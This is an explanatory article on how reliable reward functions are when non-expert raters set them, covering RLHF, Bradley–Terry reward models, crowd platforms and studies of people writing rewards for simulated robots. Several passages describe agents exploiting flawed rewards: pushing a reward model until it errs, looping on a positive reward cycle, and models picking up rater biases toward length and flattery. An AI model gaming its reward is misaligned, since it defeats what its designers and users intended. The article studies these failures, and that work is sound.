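# Reward Functions from Crowds: How Reliable Are Objectives Set by Non-Expert Raters?

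## How a reward function works and how a crowd supplies one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. It is the only measure of the agent's success, so an error in the reward function becomes an error in what the agent does. Engineers have traditionally written reward functions themselves. In many systems, including chatbots, the reward now comes from other people, who assign points, approve or disapprove of actions, or judge samples of the agent's work. These raters are often non-experts, with no training in AI or in the subject they judge. The reliability of an objective set by such raters depends on how the algorithm uses their answers, who they are, and what kinds of mistakes they make.

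### States, actions and return

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The agent has two actions, turning the heater on and turning it off. It receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". The agent starts with a more or less random policy and adjusts it over many attempts to earn more reward.

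What the agent maximises is the return: the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually discounted. For a run τ of H steps, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h, R(s_h, a_h) is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value with each step of delay. In a task that never ends, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite.

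Suppose the room starts at 65°F, warms by two degrees in each step with the heater on and cools by two with it off, and the run lasts six steps. Under the policy above, the temperatures are 65, 67, 69, 71, 69 and 71. The last four are in range, so the return is 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵, or about 2.79. An agent that never turns the heater off passes through 65, 67, 69, 71, 73 and 75, so its return is only 0.9² + 0.9³, or about 1.54. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the task. In this room, the policy that switches at 70 is optimal.

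If the reward were instead one point for every degree the room gains, the optimal policy would be to leave the heater on permanently. The learning algorithm works equally well with either reward, but the second is misspecified, meaning that its optimal policy differs from the behaviour the designer intended.

### Four ways to supply a reward

The most direct way for people to supply a reward function is to write the numbers themselves. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave people a table of facts and robot actions and asked them to fill in the points. Writing the numbers gives people exact control over what the agent will maximise, but they have to foresee which behaviour the numbers will produce. The thermostat example shows how easily an innocent-looking rule can produce unintended behaviour.

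A person can also watch the agent and reward or punish single actions. This feedback is easy to learn from because it is usually clear which action it refers to. But Kaufmann and colleagues consider it impractical for a person to replace the reward function in this way, because someone has to keep watching, the agent has to wait for each reaction, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. Rewarding single steps can also create a positive reward cycle, a loop that the agent repeats to collect more reward without finishing the task.

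In a comparison, the rater watches two recordings of behaviour, or reads two answers, and picks the better one. This demands less of the rater, who does not need to be able to perform the task. The second item also gives each judgement a fixed point of reference, which is why Kaufmann and colleagues regard comparisons as easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency. However, each comparison carries very little information, so a system trained on them may attach the reward to the wrong feature of the behaviour. Some interfaces record how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the answer to a plain A or B before training.

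The last way is to rate a single output, say from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Each rater has to apply their own standard consistently, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. Developers of language models mostly train on comparisons and use ratings as supporting information, though some convert ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a question with a lower-rated one.

### From comparisons to a reward model

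A comparison contains no number, and the agent needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a hidden score R, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 raters should choose A. Training reverses this calculation to infer the gap from raters' choices. If 80 of 100 raters choose A, the gap that best explains their choices is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the data as well as scores of 101.39 and 100 do. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians,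 that comparisons can therefore establish only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

Developers fit a reward model, today usually a neural network, in this way to thousands of comparisons at once, adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can then score behaviour that no person has looked at, which makes the method affordable because the crowd only has to answer some tens of thousands of questions.

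Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an agent on a reward model fitted to human judgments. For language models, the standard pipeline has three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then collect human comparisons of its answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action, so each run ends after one step and discounting is unnecessary. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning step.

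The reward model is an approximation, and an agent that pushes hard enough for a high score will find the places where it is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, they look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D_KL measures how far the new policy has drifted from the starting policy π_ref, and τ sets the price of drifting. The penalty limits how much harm a faulty reward model can do. It does nothing to repair the fault.

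### The raters

For two decades, researchers could buy thousands of quick judgements on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for "microtasks", small jobs that take seconds or minutes. It opened in 2005 and at its peak reportedly connected more than 500,000 workers with tasks, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026, so the results of the many experiments that relied on it come from a labour market that no longer exists.

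Amazon's *FAQs* describe a simple application that asked workers for a name, an email address and a country of residence, plus identity and tax checks. Workers picked tasks from a list, followed the requester's instructions, and waited up to 30 days for the requester to approve the work and pay, or to reject it. Requesters set the price, typically a few cents a task. Amazon added a 20% fee and, according to its *Pricing*, another 20% for tasks that went to ten or more workers, which made it more expensive to collect many opinions on the same question. Requesters screened workers by their record. Workshop notes from 2019 by the Community Data Science Collective, a research group, advise requesters to require a 95% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks, and to mix in questions whose answers they already know. But an approval rate is weak evidence of good judgement, because it records how often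 earlier requesters accepted the work, and requesters have little ground for rejecting an answer on a matter of opinion.

Prolific recruits people as participants in studies and is more selective about whom it admits. Applicants join a waitlist, from which Prolific invites 13%. Of those invited, 55% pass the entry checks, so about 7% of applicants join the pool. The checks include third-party identity verification and a survey that filters out careless and AI-written answers. Researchers write their own instructions and can add attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading them will get right. They can also restrict a study to, for example, people with 50 completed studies and a perfect approval record. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a minimum of $8 an hour and a recommended rate of at least $12; Rani and colleagues paid $18.50. Prolific also charges a fee on top of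 participants' earnings, equal to a third of those earnings for academics and about 43% for businesses.

AI companies mostly buy their comparisons and ratings from vendors, who hire contractors for weeks or months. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor first agree on a long instruction document that covers priorities and corner cases, and the data then arrive in weekly batches. In a typical six-week contract, the buyer uses the early batches for calibration and expects to discard much of them. Mercor, one of the best-known firms that place contractors with AI companies, hired more than 30,000 of them in 2025. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor uses an AI interviewer to interview applicants by video and requires those it hires to install time-tracking software. Contractors can still be rushed. One in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* saw a client slash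 the time allowed for each task and withhold pay for tasks that ran over.

Contractors differ too much in skill to be treated as one group. The Swedish outlet Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, cites a Mercor compilation that puts hourly pay at $31 for the average AI trainer, $12 to $25 for simple tasks, and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. A doctor who grades medical answers is an expert in the subject, even without any training in AI. Non-expert raters are people who do general tasks or grade answers outside their own field.

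### Where an objective goes wrong

An objective can fail at three points between the designer's intention and the reward the agent receives, and each failure needs a different remedy.

The rater may want something other than what the designer intended. Someone who likes a warm room will reward 75°F because they prefer it, not by mistake. According to Lambert, it is still an open question whether professional crowd workers follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values. Pay can also influence ratings, since workers paid by the task gain from finishing quickly. The remedies for these mismatches are clearer instructions, different raters or different incentives.

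A rater may want the right thing but express it badly. The person who awarded a point for every degree wanted a comfortable room and did not notice that the reward would keep rising after the room became too hot. Expertise only partly prevents such mistakes. Rani and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that even reinforcement learning specialists write inaccurate reward functions. A better interface helps, as does letting raters see the resulting behaviour before the reward is final.

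An algorithm may misinterpret feedback even when the rater has expressed it well. TAMER and COACH, two methods for training an agent on a person's live feedback, interpret that feedback differently. TAMER treats feedback on an action as a sample of the return to expect from that action if the agent goes on to behave optimally. COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action is than the agent's current behavior. If a trainer praises a thermostat for heating a cold room and stops once it does so every time, the score falls from 1 to 0. The trainer has made no mistake, but under TAMER's assumption the drop means that heating has lost its value, while under COACH's it means that the agent has learned the lesson.

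The Bradley–Terry model makes a similar assumption. A 60–40 split yields a gap of about 0.41 whether all 100 raters found the answers nearly equal or 60 strongly preferred one and 40 strongly preferred the other. Rani and colleagues observe that people who give feedback or comparisons have less control over how the system interprets them than people who write the reward function directly. Writing the reward function therefore carries more risk that the person will specify the wrong thing, while giving comparisons carries more risk that the algorithm will misread them.

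### Error, reliability and validity

Combining answers from more raters reduces random errors, which vary from rater to rater, but not systematic errors, which raters share. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking the better of two answers, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. Suppose instead that the shorter answer is better, but each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the longer one because it looks more thorough. A majority of eleven will then be wrong 92% of the time, and its verdict will look more reliable than a single rater's. Lambert lists preferences for length, flattery and certain kinds of formatting among the biases that pass from raters into finished models.

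Reliability is how consistently the same rater or different raters answer the same question. Validity is how well the answers measure what they are meant to measure. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is reliable but not valid, and a thermostat that depends on it will keep the room at the wrong temperature. Researchers can check reliability using only the answers, by asking the same person twice or by asking several people. Amazon recommended that requesters ask several people, both to check quality and to find biases in subjective questions. This exposes a bias that only some workers have, but not one they all share, because a shared bias looks like agreement.

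To check validity, a researcher needs a standard from outside the crowd. In an experiment, this can be a true task metric, which is a measure of success that the experimenter knows and the raters do not set, such as whether the robot delivered the suitcase. Questions with known answers also provide a standard on a small scale, but only for the kinds of questions that someone has been able to answer without the crowd.

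## Prolific workers filling in tables of points for a robot

Participants in a study by Rani and colleagues wrote correct reward functions more often than correct goals for robot tasks simple enough for anyone to follow. The study tested the assumption, common among researchers, that people find it easier to state a goal than to write a reward function. In the study, a goal is a list of facts that should be true when the robot finishes, and the best plan is the shortest sequence of actions that makes them all true. A reward function is a table of points.

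### Facts, actions and points

The study used three tasks. In one, a robot carries a suitcase around a small workspace. In another, a robot stacks blocks on a table. In the third, a self-driving car picks up and drops off a passenger and has to keep its battery charged. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one for exiting the task. The reward table had a cell for every combination of a fact and an action, which made roughly 24 to 35 cells per task.

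Fifteen Prolific participants did all three tasks in both formats. For each format, they first watched a practice video alongside the matching goal or table. With the table, they could see the total rise as the robot acted. They then watched a new video and had to supply the goal or points that would make a robot behave that way. To avoid jargon, the survey used "facts" for goals and "scores" for rewards.

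In one of the practice tables, the robot earns 50 points if it exits while holding the suitcase. A task slightly simpler than the real ones shows how such a table works. The robot starts in room A next to a suitcase, and the video shows it picking up the suitcase, moving to room B, putting the suitcase down and exiting. This table produces that behaviour:

| Fact | Pick up | Move to B | Put down | Exit |
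|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is holding the suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The suitcase is on the floor of room B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Whenever the robot acts, it looks up the column for that action and collects the points for every fact that is true at that moment.

### Checking a table by value iteration

A table of points does not show directly what the robot will do. To find out, Rani and colleagues used value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best action in every state when the rules of the task are known. The section *Value Iteration* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the procedure. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary value for each state, such as 0, and then updates all the values again and again:

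$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

As before, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Every action in the study had only one possible outcome, so the sum equals the value of the next state.

With γ = 0.9, the suitcase example takes four rounds. In the first, only the state where the suitcase is already on the floor of room B gains value. It is worth 50 because the robot can exit there. In the second round, holding the suitcase in room B becomes worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. Holding it in room A is worth 40.5 after the third round, and the starting state is worth 36.45 after the fourth. The algorithm then selects the best action in each state. From the start, these are pick up, move, put down and exit. The table passes because these actions match the video.

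Suppose the writer also awards 50 points for exiting while holding the suitcase, perhaps as partial credit. Picking up the suitcase and exiting at once gives a return of 45, while delivering it still gives 36.45, so the robot will leave without delivering it. Each entry looks reasonable on its own, and the mistake appears only when someone calculates the returns.

Working out the best action in one's head is hard because later consequences can outweigh immediate points. In the textbook's example, a man called Sam is either healthy or sick and can relax or party. Partying earns more immediately, with 10 points rather than 7 when he is healthy and 2 rather than 0 when he is sick. But a sick Sam has a 50% chance of recovering if he relaxes and only a 10% chance if he parties. With a discount factor of 0.8, relaxing when sick scores higher than partying by the second round of calculation, 4.8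 to 4.24.

### Correct, underspecified and overspecified objectives

Rani and colleagues define their terms to cover both goals and rewards. An objective is correct for a given task and demonstrated behaviour if an optimal solution could produce that behaviour. Otherwise the objective is misspecified, like the table with partial credit.

An objective is underspecified if behaviours other than the intended one are also optimal. The extreme case is a table of zeros, which Rani and colleagues use in a proof. Every behaviour then earns the same return, so the demonstrated behaviour and exiting immediately are both optimal. If a reward function counts as correct whenever the demonstrated behaviour is optimal under it, a participant who submitted a table of zeros would have written a correct one. Milder cases are common. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* describes a gambler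 who bets on a coin that lands heads 40% of the time and stops on reaching $100 or going broke. The only reward is for reaching $100, and a family of betting strategies is equally good at earning it. If the designer had one of those strategies in mind, this reward would not distinguish it from the others.

An objective is overspecified if it allows only the demonstrated behaviour but a smaller objective would do the same. A goal's size is the number of facts in it, and a reward table's size is the number of nonzero cells. Adding 10 points for moving to room B with the suitcase makes the suitcase table overspecified, because the robot would deliver the suitcase without the extra entry, which only raises the return to 45.45. A goal that lists "the robot is in room B" next to "the suitcase is on the floor of room B" is overspecified for the same reason. Including too much detail is usually safer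 than including too little. Rani and colleagues warn that extra detail can stop a system from finding creative solutions, whereas missing detail can lead to unexpected behaviour.

They also give a recipe for turning any correct goal into a correct reward table, which is to put the same positive number in the "exit" column for each fact in the goal. This works for a goal with one fact but can fail with two, because the table adds up points fact by fact. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot has achieved one fact and needs seven more actions to achieve the other. Exiting now earns r points, while finishing the job earns 2r × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96r, so the best policy is to exit with the job half done. The recipe needs a discount factor close enough to 1 for the length of the task, which even professional reward designers can easily overlook.

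### What the participants got right and wrong

Fifteen people doing three tasks produced 45 goals and 45 reward tables. Of these, 18% of the goals and 47% of the reward tables were correct:

| Result | Goals | Reward tables |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with nothing superfluous | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 (13%) | 16 (36%) |
| Correct but underspecified | none | 4 (9%) |
| Incorrect | 37 (82%) | 24 (53%) |

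Most of the wrong goals contained facts that were true only midway through the task. In the suitcase example, a worker making this mistake would list both "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "the suitcase is on the floor of room B". Each is true at some point in the video, but they are never true together, so no plan can achieve the goal. About three-quarters of the wrong goals included facts that did not belong. Only one in 37 seems to have merely left something out (the paper prints this as 0.027%, but the figure makes sense only as a proportion, 0.027).

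These participants described how the task unfolds when the format required them to describe how it ends. This habit does less harm in a reward table, where points for an intermediate step are often just superfluous. Of the 21 correct tables, 16 had superfluous entries.

Two follow-up studies looked for the source of the difference. In one, Rani and colleagues added animations to the videos to show when a fact stopped being true. Five new participants then got 11 of 15 goals right (73%) and 10 of 15 reward tables (67%). So much of the trouble with goals came from how the videos presented the facts.

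The other follow-up used only the suitcase task and a simpler table, with one score per fact and no columns for actions. Fifteen participants got 10 of 15 right in each format. Rani and colleagues conclude that the action columns had helped people write rewards in the main study. The results hardly support this, since 47% of reward tables were correct with the action columns and 67% without them. Rewards no longer did better than goals because goals improved even more. The suitcase task may also have been the easiest of the three, and the published results are not broken down by task.

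Fifteen other participants did the reverse exercise: given a correct goal or reward table, they chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with 33% for guessing. Recognising the right video among three is easier than filling in a table, so the gap between reading and writing tables is partly due to the test. But people who can tell how a robot will behave from a finished table could probably catch some of their own mistakes if the interface let them check.

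Tables of points took more work to write than goals, averaging 149 seconds compared with 82. Participants rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for the tables and 9.4 for goals. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier, and 11 found them more intuitive. In a small pilot, one person said of the points, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this."

Participants were also happier with their own performance when they wrote goals, rating it 14.2 out of 20 against 10.2 for rewards, even though they failed 82% of the time with goals. The paper does not say whether higher scores are better, but people in the prediction task, who were nearly always right, gave themselves 17.3 and 15.4. A developer who chose between the formats by asking users would have picked the one that produced more errors.

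### Are non-experts equally good at both?

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are equally capable of using rewards and goals, but call their findings preliminary. The study counts against the assumption that goals are easier to get right, because goals had no clear lead in any version of the test. However, the samples are too small to establish the stronger claim that people do equally well with both. Even if the 15 answers in a follow-up are independent, 10 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 85%. In the follow-up with animated videos, the answers are not independent, because five people gave three each.

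The scoring also favours rewards. An underspecified table counts as correct if the demonstrated behaviour is one of the best options, but a goal with a missing fact counts as incorrect because the shortest plan will usually skip part of what the video showed. Counting the four underspecified tables as incorrect lowers the success rate for rewards in the main study from 47% to 38%, or 17 of 45. Accepting the one goal that only left something out would raise the rate for goals from 18% to 20%. Rewards have the higher success rate either way, but 38% is the better estimate of how often a participant's table would reliably produce the behaviour in the video.

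For anyone who wants to use such tables, the failure rate matters more than the comparison with goals. More than half of the tables failed in the main study, and a third failed in each follow-up. Specialists also write faulty reward functions, so it would be unfair to expect perfection. The participants were not all novices, since five of the 15 in the main study had taken an AI course and three described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. The results do not show whether they did better than the rest.

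The tasks gave superfluous points little chance to cause failures. They had few facts, no chance events and, according to Rani and colleagues, no loops in which the robot could get stuck. With loops, superfluous points can keep the robot from finishing its task. The suitcase table, for example, gave an extra 10 points for moving to room B with the suitcase. If the robot could also carry the suitcase back to room A, the table would contain a positive reward cycle, because the robot could earn those 10 points on every second step. Going back and forth forever would give a return of 47.4, compared with 45.45 for delivering the suitcase, so the robot would never finish. More than a third of the participants' tables were correct but overspecified, and some might have failed this way in a less restricted task.

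### Working out the aim

Participants in the study watched a video of the right behaviour and translated it into facts or points, so they never had to decide what the robot should do. Someone who wants a helpful household robot has no such video, and may have only a vague idea of how the robot should behave.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for non-experts that starts with this missing step. The person lists everything they want and asks why each item matters. Someone who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks is trying to save time, and someone who wants to avoid tolls is trying to save money. The person then picks measurable quantities, such as the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars, and removes those that duplicate others.

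The weights come from hypothetical choices, such as between a 20-minute trip for $12 and a 30-minute trip for $5. Each answer rules out the weightings inconsistent with it. An algorithm picks questions that split the remaining weightings roughly in half, so it should need few questions to weight a handful of quantities.

Because every question divides the weightings that earlier answers have not ruled out, the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, since it leaves no conflicts to resolve. It is also a risk with fallible raters, because a single careless answer permanently excludes the right weighting and no later question will reveal the mistake. Shi and Knox describe the process and its theory but have not yet shown how well real users would do with it.

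Another option is to describe the aim in words and have a language model write the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried this with Gemini 3 on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving. They knew the true reward function in each case and could describe it to the model in great detail, but the functions it wrote were often no closer to the true one than those it wrote with no description of the reward.

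Their alternative has the language model propose a few measurable features, then learns the weights from comparisons of imagined outcomes. One comparison might be between a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. The resulting reward functions were closer to the true ones than those the model wrote directly. However, the comparisons came from a simulation based on the true reward or from a language model that had read a description of the objectives. Real people might answer less consistently, especially about outcomes nobody has seen.

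### Defining a reward in conversation

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a method that combines words with examples, and tests it on people. The user names a value that the agent should follow, such as respect. The system sorts a large pool of recordings into groups of similar behaviour and shows a typical one from each group. For each recording shown, the user writes one to three sentences on whether the agent is being respectful and why.

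A language model then predicts which features the user is relying on and suggests others. If someone objected to an agent leaving its own orchard, for example, the system might suggest also considering whether the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples. Users can reject these suggestions, or revise their definition and judge the recordings again.

Next, the system asks about recordings that the language model finds hard to classify. The model assigns a probability p₁ to the word "respectful" and p₀ to "disrespectful", and the system calculates its uncertainty as

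$$U=1-|p_1-p_0|$$

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90. The user explains the most uncertain recording, and the explanation becomes part of the conversation. At the end, the language model serves as the reward model. It receives the whole conversation and a text version of a new recording, and returns 1 if the behaviour fits the user's definition and 0 otherwise.

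Blair and colleagues ran two studies with people from the University of Waterloo. In one, 21 participants defined respectful behavior for an agent that picks apples on a grid of four orchards, each with its own owner. More than half of them were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. In the other, nine participants decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve in accidents where someone was bound to be hurt. This group was more familiar with reinforcement learning, so its answers are weaker evidence about non-experts.

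The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, and Blair and colleagues checked how well different reward models predicted 20 of those labels. They compared the full method with a language model that had the user's explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on the other 30 labels:

| Reward model | Respect | Self-driving car |
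|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful recordings, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue did best in that study, using four explained recordings per person where the neural networks used 30 labels. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance because participants meant different things by respect. In the car study, people agreed more, and both neural networks beat the dialogue by at least 12 points. The networks had an advantage there because they received each scenario as a ready-made list of 26 numbers. With pictures as input, a network trained on one person's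 labels scored 67%, about the same as the dialogue.

Some of the participants' criteria would not have fitted into a table like the one in Rani and colleagues' study. In a longer preprint of the same work, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), Blair and colleagues list 12 features that people used to judge respect. One was whether the agent picked up rubbish before it took apples, and another was whether it entered a neighbour's orchard only after the neighbour had entered its own. Both depend on the order of events. A table that awards points for what is true now cannot capture them unless its designer adds facts about what happened earlier. A language model that reads the whole recording can take the order into account.

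It is less clear that reflection caused the improvement of 9 points in one study and 12 in the other. According to the preprint, the language model without reflection received only the explanations from the opening phase, so it also missed what users said about the most uncertain recordings. The 2025 paper describes a fairer comparison, in which each model had both kinds of examples, but it reports the same accuracy figures. The two versions also name different language models, GPT-4 Turbo in the preprint and gpt-3.5 in the later paper.

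Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Explanations they gave before the change are bound to predict their later labels less well. The language model may also have steered people towards criteria it had proposed, in which case part of the higher accuracy would come from users moving closer to the model. A control group that labelled the scenarios without the conversation would help separate the two effects.

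Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were a fairly uniform group and that calling a language model throughout training would be expensive. They also did not train an agent on the results. They cite earlier work in which agents were about as accurate as the reward models that trained them, and expect the same here. But a balanced accuracy of 68% means the reward model misjudges about one recording in three, averaged over the two classes. An agent in training would repeat whatever earned a 1, including behaviour the user would have called disrespectful. Rani and colleagues' check is stricter in this respect because they use value iteration to compute the behaviour that follows from the whole reward function.

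## Reward functions written by specialists, and a proposal to combine independent ones

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small simulated world by choosing just four numbers. Fewer than half wrote one that worked wherever the food and water were. The result gives a standard for judging non-experts. Other researchers want to combine the reward functions collected in the study, hoping that different people's mistakes will cancel out.

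### The Hungry Thirsty task

The agent moves around a small grid that has some internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but at each later step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again.

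The agent's aim is to eat as much as possible, so the true task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The best policy is to drink when thirsty, walk to the food, and eat until thirsty again.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them in a fixed order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty. The true task metric is also a reward function of this form, [0, 0, 1, 1].

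### How the specialists did

The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. To qualify, they had to have researched or used reinforcement learning, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train agents, plot how much the agents ate, watch them move, and revise the reward. Everyone received $40, and those who trained the ten best agents received another $10.

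To test a reward, Booth and colleagues used value iteration to find the best policy under it, with the discount factor the participant had chosen. They ran this policy and the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1] for 100 episodes each. If both agents ate equally well, the reward was valid for that placement of food and water. The placement changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so a good reward had to be valid for all 12 placements.

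The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid and struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid. The number of valid rewards depended heavily on the layout:

| Food and water | 6×6 grid | 4×4 grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In adjacent corners (easiest) | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 83% |
| In opposite corners (hardest) | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 47% |

By coincidence, 47% of the Prolific workers' reward tables in the main study were also correct. This does not show that the two groups are equally good, because their tasks differed. The specialists had far fewer numbers to fill in and could watch the results, but they had to deal with chance events and changing layouts.

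### A reward that makes the agent drink forever

One participant, P25, wrote the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the highest number is for being fed and not thirsty, which seems sensible.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that drinks at every step is always hungry. It is thirsty about 10% of the time and not thirsty the other 90%, so its average reward per step is

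$$0.9\times 0.3-0.1\times 1=0.17$$

Now suppose that the agent does what P25 intended. After drinking, it walks towards the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and returns to the water. If thirst strikes on the way to the food, it turns back at once. It reaches food that is 3 steps away on 73% of trips (0.9³), but food that is 9 steps away on only 39% (0.9⁹). These are the distances in the easiest and hardest layouts of the 4×4 grid. An average round trip then divides up as follows:

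| Steps per round trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Total | 13.7 | 17.1 |

Multiplying each row by P25's number for it and dividing by the length of the trip gives an average of 0.32 per step when the food is 3 steps away. The agent should therefore go and eat, since never leaving the water gives only 0.17. When the food is 9 steps away, the average for the trip falls to −0.08, and the agent does better by staying at the water. The trip is the better choice up to a distance of four steps, and staying is better from five.

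The calculation leaves out discounting, the 200-step limit and the agent's starting position, and it compares only two policies. But it reproduces a published result for another participant, P23, whose reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Under this reward, drinking forever earns about 0.45 per step, compared with 0.62 for walking to nearby food and 0.39 for walking to distant food. This matches Booth and colleagues' finding that P23's reward was valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones.

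### Ranking situations by how good they are

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked situations by how good they are and turned the ranking into numbers. One participant, P25, explained aloud that being fed and not thirsty was best, so it got 1, while being hungry and thirsty was worst and got −1. The other two situations fell in between, with thirst counting as worse than hunger.

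The ranking reasonably describes the agent's condition at any one moment. But a learning algorithm adds up the numbers over time, so an agent that gets 0.3 for a middling situation can get it again at every step it stays there. Only 30% of participants said anything to suggest that they had considered how rewards accumulate.

Noticing the problem did not always prevent it. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23's submitted reward still gives 0.5 for that state.

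Avoiding a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty is not enough either. P28's reward, [−1.0, −0.05, −0.25, 1.0], gives the agent a small penalty in that state. By the same rough calculation, the agent loses about 0.15 per step by drinking forever and 0.21 by walking to food 9 steps away. The large penalty for being both hungry and thirsty causes this, because the agent incurs it all the way back to the water. Another participant, P5, noticed this effect in their own reward and revised it.

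A valid reward was easy to write. The instructions said that the goal was to eat as much as possible, which can be written as [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues report that every available algorithm could learn from this reward. Yet 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Specialists have a good reason to shape rewards in harder tasks, where an agent may never reach the goal by chance. In this task, shaping was unnecessary and gave participants more ways to make mistakes.

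### Overfitting a reward to an algorithm

In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error, training an agent, seeing what it did and then changing the reward. This can lead to overfitting, in which a reward works well with the algorithm and settings its author used but does worse than an alternative reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

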